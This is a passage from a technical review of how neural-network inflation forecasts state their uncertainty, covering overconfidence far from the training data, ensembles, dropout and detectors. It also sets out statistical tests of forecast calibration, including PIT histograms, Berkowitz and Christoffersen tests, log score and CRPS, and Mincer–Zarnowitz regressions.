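Seitzer and colleagues' remedy multiplies each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance, with the multiplier held fixed when computing the update. A power of 0.5 generally gave the best compromise between accurate means and good likelihoods. It divides each error's influence on the mean by the standard deviation rather than the variance. The 2022 inflation network's loss, *e*²/*h* + *h*, also does this, because *h* is a standard deviation. The redesigned network uses the normal likelihood, so it is more exposed to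 this problem. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues rely on their constraint on average volatility to stop the network from using the variance to account for variation that the mean should explain.

### When networks fall back on the average

Some evidence suggests that networks extrapolate predictably rather than wildly. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. The new data included distortions, such as added noise, and natural changes, such as sketches in place of photographs. The more the new data differed from the training data, the closer the outputs came to the best constant forecast, the one a network would give if it had to ignore its inputs. For networks that output a mean and a variance, the predicted variance rose as the images differed more from the training images.

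The authors' explanation is that a trained network's weights respond to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well, so its signal fades from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on constants that training set near the average. They also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network.

If economic networks behaved this way, they would be fairly safe on unfamiliar data, but their warnings would be modest. The best constant forecast has the long-run mean and spread of the outcomes, so the uncertainty band would widen only to roughly that spread. This mechanism can't explain the 2020 warning, when stated uncertainty rose far above every earlier peak.

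The difference probably lies in the inputs. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an unfamiliar image contains ordinary numbers in an unusual arrangement. In 2020 the numbers themselves were far larger than before, and the straight-line results apply to inputs of that kind.

### Overconfident classifiers and Bayesian last layers

The best-known proof of overconfidence concerns classifiers, which compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities using exponentials. Far from the data, every score follows a straight line, so one class's lead over the others keeps growing and its probability approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes. The theorem doesn't imply that a regression network's variance must shrink, because that depends on the slope of the output that sets the variance.

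Forecasters that work like classifiers can look very certain when their inputs are extreme. Baruník and Hanus (2024), in *Taming data-driven probability distributions*, built a network that uses 216 variables to forecast the whole distribution of an economic series. The network outputs the probability that the outcome will fall below each of a set of thresholds, rather than a variance. A sigmoid function turns each raw output into a probability, so 5 becomes 99.3% and −5 becomes 0.7%. If ReLU layers feed those outputs, extreme inputs will tend to push every probability towards 0 or 100%, which puts nearly all the probability between two neighbouring thresholds or beyond the last one.

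Baruník and Hanus also describe a version with long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which carry information from one period to the next. The outputs of these layers always lie between −1 and 1. If they feed the final step directly, extreme inputs can't make the forecast completely certain, but its stated uncertainty also can't keep rising as the shock grows.

Bayesian methods replace a network's single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, and average the resulting forecasts. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to stop confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data. The network's score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance from the data, so their ratio, and with it the confidence, approaches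 a limit. The proof covers only classification into two classes. The limit depends on how widely the weights are assumed to vary before the data are seen, and raising that setting also reduces confidence near the training data, where high confidence may be justified.

In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledged that the limit could still be far too high. They added an infinite series of ReLUs with kinks further and further out. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and confidence falls to an even split between the classes.

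For an inflation forecast, a Bayesian last layer would add an uncertainty band that widens with distance from the training data, even if the network's variance output falls. But the band can be too narrow by the same factor at every distance. Suppose the network estimates a slope of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true slope is zero. At a distance of 10, the forecast misses by 5 points with a standard deviation of 1. At 40, it misses by 20 points with a standard deviation of 4, so both misses are 5 standard deviations.

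### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting values. Its total variance is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their mean forecasts. If five networks have mean forecasts for inflation of −6%, −2%, 0%, 3% and 5%, each with a variance of 1, the variance of the means is 14.8, so the total is 15.8 and the standard deviation is about 4. If all five forecast −6%, the standard deviation is 1, even if actual inflation is far from −6%.

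Networks with the same design and similar data may well make the same mistake, and then the ensemble gives no warning. In a recent example, Rocha and colleagues used a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre, and asked for its value far from the training data. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of these distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles gave wrong answers to the same queries with low stated uncertainty. Measures based on distance from the training data sorted the queries no better, since they marked the answerable ones as the most uncertain. But this was one artificial function with an exact rule to find. Economists have no such rule for inflation, so they have more reason to be cautious about distant inputs.

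Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper way to get disagreement from a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training, to stop the network from relying too much on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so when forecasting, repeats the forecast many times and uses the spread. If only the last layer has dropout, the variance of the output is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 a_i^2$$

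where *p* is the share of units switched off, *a* is a unit's output and *w* is its weight. The formula has no term for how much training data lay nearby. With *p* at 0.2 the fraction is 0.25, and with *p* at 0.5 it is 1, so with the same weights the band would double in width simply because the researcher chose a different setting.

Detlefsen and colleagues compared these methods on more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, enough data for a good estimate of the true variance on each day of the year. Dropout, a Bayesian network and a network with a plain variance output all severely underestimated that variance, while an ensemble did nearly as well as their own method. However, this comparison used familiar data. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work that found dropout and ensembles useful for calibration on familiar data but unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

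### Evidential regression

Evidential regression tries to get both noise and ignorance from one network in a single pass. The network outputs a forecast plus three numbers that describe a distribution over the possible means and variances. In the usual notation these are *α*, *β* and *ν*, where *ν* acts like a count of the observations supporting the forecast. The two kinds of uncertainty are

$$\text{noise} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

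Very different splits between noise and ignorance can produce the same forecast. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *ν* = 1, noise and ignorance both have a variance of 1. With *α* = 2, *β* = 0.4 and *ν* = 0.25, noise is 0.4 and ignorance is 1.6. The total is 2 in both cases, and the predictive distributions are identical because *β* and *ν* affect them only through *β*(1 + *ν*)/*ν*. No set of outcomes can therefore favour one split over the other. Evidential methods add a penalty to the loss to address this, so the stated ignorance depends on that penalty as well as on the data. This is an example of the earlier result that no loss based on outcomes can guarantee faithful reports of ignorance.

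Nothing forces *ν* to fall on unfamiliar inputs either, because it is also the output of a network that may extrapolate in a straight line. Detlefsen and colleagues used a related design, in which the network outputs a distribution over the variance. This noticeably improved their forecasts on standard test data, but they still had to add a separate rule based on distance to make the variance rise away from the training data.

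### Detectors of unusual inputs

That rule is a simple detector. It measures the distance from a new input to the nearest of a set of points that represent the training data, and blends two variances:

$$\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma^2_{\text{network}} + w\,\eta$$

The weight *w* rises from about 0 near the data to 1 far away, where the variance becomes *η*, which is fixed in advance. If *η* is 25, the variance of 0.007 in the softplus example becomes 25 on an input far enough from the data. This removes the worst false confidence, but the width of the uncertainty band far from the data is now an assumption. An economist who set *η* at 100 would get a band twice as wide there from the same data.

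Other detectors estimate how probable an input is under a model of the training data. Hein and colleagues avoided these because researchers had found that such models can assign high probability to images very different from the training images. They trained classifiers to give all classes equal probability on artificial noise, which also reduced overconfidence on many unfamiliar images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably becomes more probable than the original ones far from the training data. Both methods were designed for classifiers, so an inflation forecaster using the extra class would have to decide how wide a forecast range it should correspond to.

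A detector also can't distinguish harmless novelty from novelty that ruins forecasts. One based on distance would probably have flagged the first quarter of 2021 too, because the inputs still included the extremes of 2020. An economist who acted on that warning would have discarded a good forecast of rising inflation.

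## How is a full predictive distribution tested against outcomes?

Calibration can be tested without knowing how a network arrived at its stated uncertainty. The statistician Philip Dawid held in 1984 that one should judge forecasts only by comparing them with outcomes, whatever method produced them. According to Gneiting and colleagues, Dawid proposed doing this with the probability integral transform (PIT).

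Nobody observes the true distribution for a quarter, even afterwards, and it may differ from one quarter to the next. The PIT lets us test forecasts without knowing that distribution. If a forecast is correct, the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the forecast's 10% quantile, a 20% chance of falling below its 20% quantile, and so on, so the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1. This holds for narrow and wide forecasts alike, so PITs from calm and turbulent quarters can go into one sample. If each forecast also makes full use of past outcomes, its PIT is uniform whatever happened before, so earlier PITs cannot help to predict it. Diebold and colleagues proved this for one-step forecasts.

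### Reading a PIT histogram

Forecasters usually start with a histogram of 10 or 20 bars, whose shape hints at what went wrong. If both the forecasts and the true distributions are normal, these are the shares of PITs to expect:

| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation half the true one | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
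| Standard deviation twice the true one | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Mean one standard deviation too low | 1% | 12% | 39% | Tilt |

A U shape can also come from errors in the mean, even when the stated standard deviation matches the noise. For example, if the mean is one standard deviation too high in half the quarters and one too low in the other half, the lowest and highest tenths of the PIT range each get about 20% of the PITs instead of 10%.

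Small samples make these shapes hard to see. With 160 quarters, the expected count for a correct forecaster is 16 PITs in each tenth, but anything from 9 to 23 is unremarkable. With 40 quarters, the expected count is 4, and anything from 1 to 8 is unremarkable.

Diebold and colleagues also check the order of the PITs. They square each PIT's distance from the average, which measures how surprising the outcome was in either direction, and see whether large values follow one another. They tested forecasts of 4,298 daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1979 to 1995. Forecasting the same normal distribution every day gave a histogram that was too high in the middle and at both ends, because most returns were small and a few were huge. Large squared distances also clustered strongly. A GARCH model removed the clustering, even though they had estimated it on data ending in 1978. The histogram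 was still slightly too high at both ends, because the model's normal distribution had tails that were too thin.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling

If the forecasts are calibrated, the share of PITs at or below any number *u* between 0 and 1 should be about *u*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the actual share and *u*. With *n* independent PITs from correct forecasts, this gap exceeds about 1.36/√*n* only 5% of the time. That threshold is 0.11 for 160 quarters (40 years) and 0.21 for 40 quarters (10 years). A normal forecast with half the true standard deviation produces a gap of 0.16 in the long run, so the test would usually detect it with 40 years of data but often miss it with 10.

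The gap is necessarily small near 0 and 1, so this test is weak in the tails. The Anderson–Darling test gives the tails more weight:

$$A^2 = n\int_0^1 \frac{\big(\text{share of PITs} \le u \;-\; u\big)^2}{u(1-u)}\,du$$

The same gap counts about 25 times as much at *u* = 0.01 as at *u* = 0.5.

Diebold and colleagues object that when tests like Kolmogorov–Smirnov reject a forecast, they don't show why. The PITs may have the wrong distribution, be dependent, or both. Another drawback for crises is that one disastrous quarter hardly affects the result. In a sample of 160, a single outcome, however extreme, changes the share of PITs below any level by at most 1/160. The fall in prices in spring 2020 has a PIT of 0.00007 under the illustrative 2% forecast. Even in the Anderson–Darling test, that PIT adds only about 0.06 to a statistic with a 5% threshold of about 2.5.

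### Berkowitz's normal transform

In 2001 the economist Jeremy Berkowitz proposed a test in which the size of a miss matters more. It converts each PIT to the value that has the same probability under a standard normal distribution:

$$z_t = \Phi^{-1}(\text{PIT}_t)$$

For a normal forecast, *z* is simply the error divided by the stated standard deviation. If the forecasts are correct, the *z* values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Berkowitz's test fits the equation

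$$z_t = c + \rho z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

and compares its likelihood with the likelihood when *c* = 0, *ρ* = 0 and *ε* has variance 1. A *c* far from zero indicates bias, a variance above 1 indicates bands that are too narrow, and a *ρ* far from zero indicates errors that past errors could have predicted. The 5% threshold for the likelihood ratio statistic is 7.8. If 159 outcomes behave as expected and one lands 10 stated standard deviations away, the estimated variance rises to about 1.6 and the statistic to about 22. One quarter can therefore decide the result.

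Yet a forecaster who never warns can still pass the test. In the earlier example, errors have a standard deviation of 1 point in nine quarters out of ten and 4 points in the tenth, so the overall standard deviation is √2.5, or 1.58. If a forecaster states a normal distribution with this standard deviation every quarter, the *z* values have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between neighbouring quarters, which meets all three of Berkowitz's conditions.

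Ghalanos notes in *BerkowitzTest*, the manual page for a software version, that the test does not check whether *z* is normal. The software therefore adds the Jarque–Bera test, which checks for lopsidedness and too many extreme values. This would expose the forecaster above, because the rare turbulent quarters produce far more extreme values than a normal distribution allows. But if a forecaster stated the exact mixture of calm and turbulent errors every quarter, the *z* values would be normal and the forecasts would still give no warning of turbulence. *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests* discusses three cases from risk management in which likelihood ratio tests fail to detect incorrect forecasts, and also recommends additional diagnostics.

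The equation also assumes one particular form of dependence. *A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain-Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019) proposes a joint test of distribution and dependence that avoids this assumption.

### Christoffersen's tests of coverage and independence

Christoffersen's tests need only a record of whether each outcome fell inside its interval. If 95% intervals are correct, each quarter's outcome has a 5% chance of falling outside (a miss), whatever happened earlier. The coverage test checks whether the overall miss rate is compatible with 5%, and the independence test checks whether a miss is more likely after another miss than after an outcome inside its interval. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of both properties.

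Suppose that 8 of 160 outcomes miss, exactly the expected 5%, so the coverage statistic is zero. If the misses come in two runs of four, 6 of the 8 misses are followed by another miss, while 2 of the 151 hits are followed by a miss. The independence statistic is then about 33, above its 5% significance threshold of 3.84, and the forecaster fails. If no two misses are adjacent, the statistic is about 0.9 and the forecaster passes.

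These thresholds come from large-sample theory and can mislead in short samples. With no misses in 40 quarters, the coverage statistic is 4.1, which is high enough to reject correct coverage at the 5% level. But correct 95% intervals produce no misses in 40 quarters 13% of the time.

Recording only whether each outcome fell inside the forecast interval also discards a lot of information. An outcome just outside the interval counts the same as one ten standard deviations away. Correct coverage at one level doesn't guarantee correct coverage at another. Gneiting and colleagues checked 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. A standard time-series model's 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%.

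### Independent of what?

Tests of independence usually compare each PIT or miss with earlier ones. They detect late reactions, such as a band that stays narrow through a long crisis. They cannot detect a failure to warn of a crisis that begins after calm quarters, or of turbulent quarters that occur singly and at random.

*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) gives a condition that covers these cases. A forecast based on some body of information is ideal, meaning it makes the best possible use of that information, if and only if its PIT is uniform and independent of that information. If wide credit spreads preceded turbulent quarters, for example, the forecaster who always states the same mixture would fail this check when the information includes spreads. The result depends on the information considered, so a forecaster can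 be ideal relative to past inflation but far from ideal relative to the news of March 2020.

### Forecasts several quarters ahead

Inflation forecasts made four quarters ahead in two neighbouring quarters are exposed to shocks in three of the same future quarters, so one large shock can make several PITs extreme. Even correct forecasts *h* quarters ahead can have correlated PITs up to *h* − 1 quarters apart. Tests that assume independence would then reject correct forecasts too often.

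Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the PITs into *h* series that do not overlap and dividing the significance level among them. For four-quarter forecasts over forty years, this gives four series of 40 PITs, each tested at the 1.25% level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold rises to about 0.25, so the test would usually miss a halved standard deviation, which produces a gap of 0.16. They thought this loss of power unimportant for the huge datasets in finance, but quarterly economic data are much scarcer.

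*Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments* (2011) instead uses averages of powers of the transformed outcomes. For example, a uniform PIT has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3. The test compares such averages with their theoretical values while allowing for the correlation, so there is no need to split the sample.

### Estimated parameters

The usual thresholds are valid only if the forecast distribution was not fitted to the test data. Estimating its parameters from those data makes the PITs more uniform, so the test rejects too rarely. For a normal distribution with an estimated mean and standard deviation, the correct 5% Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is about 0.89/√*n* rather than 1.36/√*n*.

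Testing on later data removes this advantage, but the estimated parameters still differ from the best ones, which changes the thresholds unless the training sample is much longer than the test sample. *Predictive Density Evaluation* (Corradi and Swanson, 2005) shows that the standard thresholds can be wrong even if the researcher knows the parameters, because the PITs can be correlated. For example, if inflation depends on the last two quarters but a model uses only the last one, its forecasts may be exactly right given that quarter, with uniform PITs, but the PITs will be correlated.

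Corradi and Swanson compare several remedies. Jushan Bai's test transforms the statistic to cancel the effect of estimation, but it may miss dependence among the PITs. Yongmiao Hong and Haitao Li's test compares the joint density of pairs of PITs with the flat density that independent, uniform PITs would have. It detects both dependence and non-uniformity, but the researcher has to choose how much to smooth the data. Corradi and Swanson's own test allows for models that omit relevant history, and it finds its thresholds by repeatedly resampling the data.

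These remedies test whether the model would be correct with the best possible parameters. *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2016; journal version 2019) describes tests of the forecasts as issued, with estimation error included. One-step forecasts need no correction for that error, so researchers can use a fixed table of thresholds, but forecasts further ahead need different thresholds. The approach suits a neural network with two million parameters, where nobody can say what the best parameters would be. According to the paper, it also covers models estimated once on a fixed sample. A rejection applies to the whole procedure, including the amount of training data, so the same model could pass with a longer training sample.

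### Errors that cancel

Even uniform and independent PITs do not prove that forecasts are ideal. In one of Gneiting and colleagues' simulations, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, a forecaster gives each task at random to one of three students. One student's mean is always 0.5 true standard deviations too high, another's is always 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but states a standard deviation 1.3 times the true one. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors almost cancel. In the long run, the share of PITs below any level differs from the correct share by at most 0.0032. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold shrinks to that size only after about 180,000 forecasts.

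The third student resembles a network that gives false warnings. The student's 90% intervals contain the outcome close to 90% of the time overall, but the wide ones contain it 97% of the time and the narrower ones only 86%.

Errors in the stated uncertainty can also cancel over time. Suppose a quarterly forecaster states 1.5 times the true standard deviation for thirty years, then two-thirds of it for ten. The 95% intervals should miss about 0.4 outcomes in the first period and 7.7 in the second. The total is about 8 misses in 160 quarters, which matches the nominal 5% rate even though every interval had the wrong width.

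### Tests for unstable periods

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, designed a test for this kind of cancellation. Its hypothesis is that the PITs are uniform at every date, not just on average. For any level *r*, let *D*(*τ*, *r*) measure the excess of PITs at or below *r* in the first fraction *τ* of the sample. The excess is the number of such PITs minus the expected number, divided by the square root of the full sample size. The test uses

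$$Q(\tau,r) = \big[D(\tau,r) - \tau D(1,r)\big]^2 + D(1,r)^2$$

The first term is large if the early PITs have a different distribution from the PITs as a whole. The second is large if the PITs as a whole are not uniform. The researcher takes the maximum or the average over all levels and a range of dates, which in the authors' simulations ran from 15% to 85% of the way through the sample. Because the thresholds allow for this search, nobody has to pick a break date in advance. (Picking one after looking at the data would invalidate an ordinary test.)

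In simulations, this test was better than the ordinary one at detecting errors that changed over time, but worse at detecting constant errors. Rossi and Sekhposyan applied it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which US forecasters give probabilities for ranges of inflation. The average forecasts for current-year inflation from 1968 to 2011 failed the test, with an estimated break in the second quarter of 1979, around the time Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve. The forecasts were much better calibrated before the break, and after it forecasters gave far too much probability to extreme inflation. The histogram for the whole period showed that the forecasts were miscalibrated, but not that their calibration had changed.

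This test is better suited to detecting a break that lasts a decade than one that lasts two quarters. In a sample of 160, two PITs can change *D* by at most 0.16, whereas *D*(1, *r*) must reach 1.36 for an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov rejection. Researchers therefore need other methods to test a handful of crisis quarters. They also need other methods to test repeatedly as data arrive, because all these thresholds assume a single test on a fixed sample.

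### The log score and the CRPS

A calibration test can't say which of two calibrated forecasters is more useful. For that, researchers use a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report the distribution they believe. The log score is

$$\text{LogS} = -\log f(y)$$

where *f*(*y*) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome *y*. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead compares the whole cumulative distribution *F* with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

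$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

Here *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast. The second form reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so the CRPS generalises the absolute error. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome.

Gneiting and colleagues' simulation illustrates what scores add. It has four forecasters, including Hamill's forecaster, a climatological one whose forecast never changes, and an "unfocused" one who mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random. The PIT histograms of all four look flat.

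| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Both scores easily identify the ideal forecaster. They also rank the other three in the same order, but two scores won't always agree. Diebold and colleagues proved that no ranking of incorrect forecasts can suit every user. Someone who needs only the mean and someone who needs only the spread may prefer different forecasts, though everyone would do best with the correct one.

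A bad score alone is not evidence of miscalibration, because some quarters are harder to forecast than others. A correct normal forecast has an expected log score of 1.42 when the true standard deviation is 1 and 2.81 when it is 4. Gneiting and Resin use a decomposition that separates the two issues:

$$\text{mean score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. Discrimination is how much a forecaster could improve on that score after correcting any miscalibration, and miscalibration is how much worse the forecaster scores without that correction. The ideal and climatological forecasters both have zero miscalibration, so the gap of 0.34 between their log scores is entirely due to discrimination.

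### Which mistake costs more?

The choice of score matters a great deal for warnings. Suppose that the forecast mean is right and the forecaster states *k* times the true standard deviation. With normal errors, the expected log score exceeds that of a correct forecast by

$$\log k + \frac{1}{2k^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

For *k* = 3 this is 1.10 + 0.06 − 0.50, or about 0.65. For *k* = 1/3 it is −1.10 + 4.50 − 0.50, or about 2.90. The CRPS gives the opposite ranking:

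| Stated standard deviation, relative to the true one | Extra log score | Extra CRPS, in true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 47.20 | 0.18 |
| One third | 2.90 | 0.09 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Three times | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Ten times | 1.81 | 1.81 |

The log score penalises a band three times too narrow more than four times as heavily as one three times too wide, whereas the CRPS penalises the wide band exactly three times as heavily as the narrow one. Depending on the score, an economist comparing forecasts for 2020 could therefore favour either a network that overstated its uncertainty or one that gave no warning. Scores designed for volatility forecasts also have asymmetries.

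*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) splits the expected log score into two parts, which explains the score's asymmetry. The first is the score forecasters would expect if their own forecast were right, which depends only on the forecast's sharpness. The second is their actual average score minus that expectation. Tripling the standard deviation raises the first part by 1.10 but lowers the second by 0.44, because the errors turn out smaller than the forecast stated. Dividing it by three lowers the first part by 1.10 but raises the second by 4.00, because the errors are larger than stated.

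The log score penalizes narrow bands heavily, which also makes it sensitive to single outcomes. For a forecast with a standard deviation of 1, an outcome 10 points from the mean has a log score of 50.9, as much as 36 ordinary quarters combined. Its CRPS is 9.4, equal to about 17 ordinary quarters.

### How the log score and the PIT are related

The log score and the PIT measure the same thing in different ways. Let *g* be the true density for a given quarter and *f* the forecast density. If *g* is three times as high as *f* around some value, outcomes occur there three times as often as the forecast implies, so the corresponding PITs are three times as common as they should be. The density of the PIT is therefore *g*/*f*. Taking logarithms and averaging gives an identity that Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, trace back to work from 2001 and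 2007:

$$E\big[\log g(y) - \log f(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\text{distribution of the PIT} \,\|\, \text{uniform})$$

The left side is the expected log-score loss compared with a correct forecast. The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The loss of 0.65 for *k* = 3 is therefore also the divergence of its humped PIT distribution from uniform, and the loss of 2.90 for *k* = 1/3 is the divergence of its U-shaped one.

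The identity holds for each quarter separately, given the information available at the time, but not for a histogram that pools many quarters. The climatological forecaster's pooled histogram is flat, so its distance from uniformity is zero, yet this forecaster loses about 0.34 per period. In each period its PITs are skewed towards 0 or 1, depending on the current mean, and the skews cancel out over time. Wu and Griffin similarly note that a fixed adjustment estimated from past PITs corrects only the average error, so it is inaccurate in any period whose error differs from that average. Such an adjustment would not change the climatological forecaster's forecasts, because its pooled histogram is already flat.

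## How can one test whether predicted volatility matches the size of the errors?

The log score and the PIT evaluate the whole predicted distribution, but a warning of uncertainty concerns only its width. Economists test the width separately by comparing the predicted standard deviation (or its square, the variance) with the errors that follow.

### Ranking and scale

A warning implies both that the coming error will probably be larger than usual and that it will be about as large as the stated standard deviation. A network can correctly rank its forecasts by likely error and still state standard deviations that are far too large or too small.

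In the earlier example of 160 quarters, errors have a standard deviation of 1 point in the 144 calm quarters and 4 points in the 16 turbulent ones. The table compares four forecasters by their standardised errors, where each error is divided by the standard deviation stated for it. If the stated standard deviations have the right scale, the standardised errors have a variance of 1.

| Forecaster | Stated, calm | Stated, turbulent | Ranking | Variance of standardised errors: calm | Turbulent | All |
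|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 4 | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarmist | 1 | 40 | Right | 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Overconfident | 0.5 | 2 | Right | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Constant | 1.58 | 1.58 | None | 0.4 | 6.4 | 1 |

Suppose a central bank ignores every forecast whose stated standard deviation is more than twice the forecaster's usual level. With any of the first three forecasters, it drops the same 16 quarters, and the typical error of the remaining forecasts falls from 1.58 points to 1. The result would be the same if the alarmist had stated 4,000 points instead of 40. Goulet Coulombe argues that users would have discarded the late 2020 forecasts and kept those for 2021. This is the same kind of test, so it supports the network's ranking of forecasts by uncertainty but doesn't test the scale of that uncertainty.

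Rank correlations have the same limitation. *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (2026) reports how well a network orders stocks by volatility each day, separately from how close its predictions are to the actual level. Multiplying every prediction by ten would make the predictions far less accurate without changing the order. An exponential and a softplus applied to the same raw outputs also always rank quarters identically, even when they produce bands of very different widths.

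Herrig's neural networks for stock market risk may be a real example of forecasts that rank risk well but get its scale wrong. Their forecasts followed recent volatility about as well as a GARCH model's did, but did badly in coverage tests for 2017 and 2018.

Even correct volatility predictions rank the sizes of the errors correctly only on average. If a forecaster correctly warns that the standard deviation will be four times its calm level, and the errors are normal, the error in a warned quarter is larger than the error in a randomly chosen calm quarter 84% of the time. In the other 16%, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

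### Standardised errors by level of warning

The simplest test of scale is whether the variance of all the standardised errors is close to 1. If the forecaster is correct and the 160 errors are normally distributed, this variance falls between about 0.79 and 1.23 in 95% of samples. The overconfident forecaster clearly fails. The constant forecaster passes, and so does the alarmist, because its 16 greatly exaggerated warnings have little effect on an average over 160 quarters.

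A better test is to sort the quarters by predicted volatility and calculate the variance within each group. For a group of 16 quarters, the 95% range runs from about 0.43 to 1.80, so the alarmist, with 0.01 in the warned group, clearly fails. This is the auto-calibration check from the first section, applied only to the variance, so the constant forecaster can still pass it.

### The dynamic quantile test

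In 2004, the economists Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli proposed a test for forecasts of value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. The test also works for intervals. For a 95% interval, the researcher defines a variable that equals 0.95 when the outcome misses the interval and −0.05 when it doesn't, so it averages zero if coverage is correct. The researcher then regresses this variable on a constant, past misses, the forecast and any other information available beforehand. If the forecasts are conditionally calibrated, every coefficient should be zero apart from sampling error.

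*Time-Varying Factor-Augmented Models for Volatility Forecasting* (2025) and other studies evaluate volatility forecasts by average accuracy, which can hide a pattern that this regression would detect. For example, if the regressors include credit spreads, the regression could show that the constant forecaster's misses occur when spreads are wide. Christoffersen's independence test could fail to detect this.

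The test is much weaker against exaggerated warnings, because it ignores the size of each error. The alarmist has no misses in the 16 warned quarters, where 0.8 would be expected, but a correct forecaster would also have none 44% of the time.

### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969 to test forecasts by regressing outcomes on them. For volatility, the outcome is the squared error and the forecast is the predicted variance *v*:

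$$e_t^2 = \alpha + \beta v_t + \text{residual}$$

If the predicted variances are right, the intercept *α* is 0 and the slope *β* is 1. In the long run, the accurate forecaster's line has these values. The overconfident forecaster gets a slope of 4, since actual variances are four times the stated ones. The alarmist gets an intercept of 0.99 and a slope of 0.009, because when the stated variance rises from 1 to 1,600, the actual variance rises only from 1 to 16.

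The regression can include other variables known when the forecast was made, such as the previous squared error. The coefficients on these variables should be zero, because a good volatility forecast already uses the information in them.

The regression has a practical weakness. Squared errors scatter more when volatility is high. With normal errors, their standard deviation around the true variance is 1.4 in the calm quarters of the example and 22.6 in the turbulent ones, so the noisiest observations have the most influence. The remedy is to divide the whole equation by the predicted variance:

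$$\frac{e_t^2}{v_t} = \alpha\frac{1}{v_t} + \beta + \text{residual}$$

Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, compared the ordinary and weighted regressions on simulated daily returns, using the squared return as the measure of volatility. At a nominal 5% level, the ordinary regression rejected a perfect forecast 23% of the time with 100 observations and 10% of the time with 1,000. The weighted regression did so 11% and 6% of the time. It was also about as good at detecting wrong forecasts as the ordinary regression with twice the data. A hundred observations are 25 years of quarterly data, so the ordinary regression will probably produce many false rejections on a typical macroeconomic sample.

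### One quarter can set the slope

Suppose a network's predicted variance stays between 0.5 and 1.5 in 159 quarters and is correct in all of them. In one quarter of 2020, the network predicts a standard deviation of 12 points (a variance of 144), and its forecast misses by 10 points. The miss is about 0.8 predicted standard deviations, which is unremarkable.

In the ordinary regression, the 2020 quarter lies so far to the right of the others that the fitted line has to pass almost exactly through it. The slope is about (100 − 1)/(144 − 1), or 0.69. A miss of 1 point would have given a slope of 0, and a miss of 24 points a slope of 4. If the stated standard deviation of 12 were exactly right, the slope would fall between about 0 and 5 in 95% of cases. Although the regression uses 160 quarters, its slope depends almost entirely on the random error in one of them.

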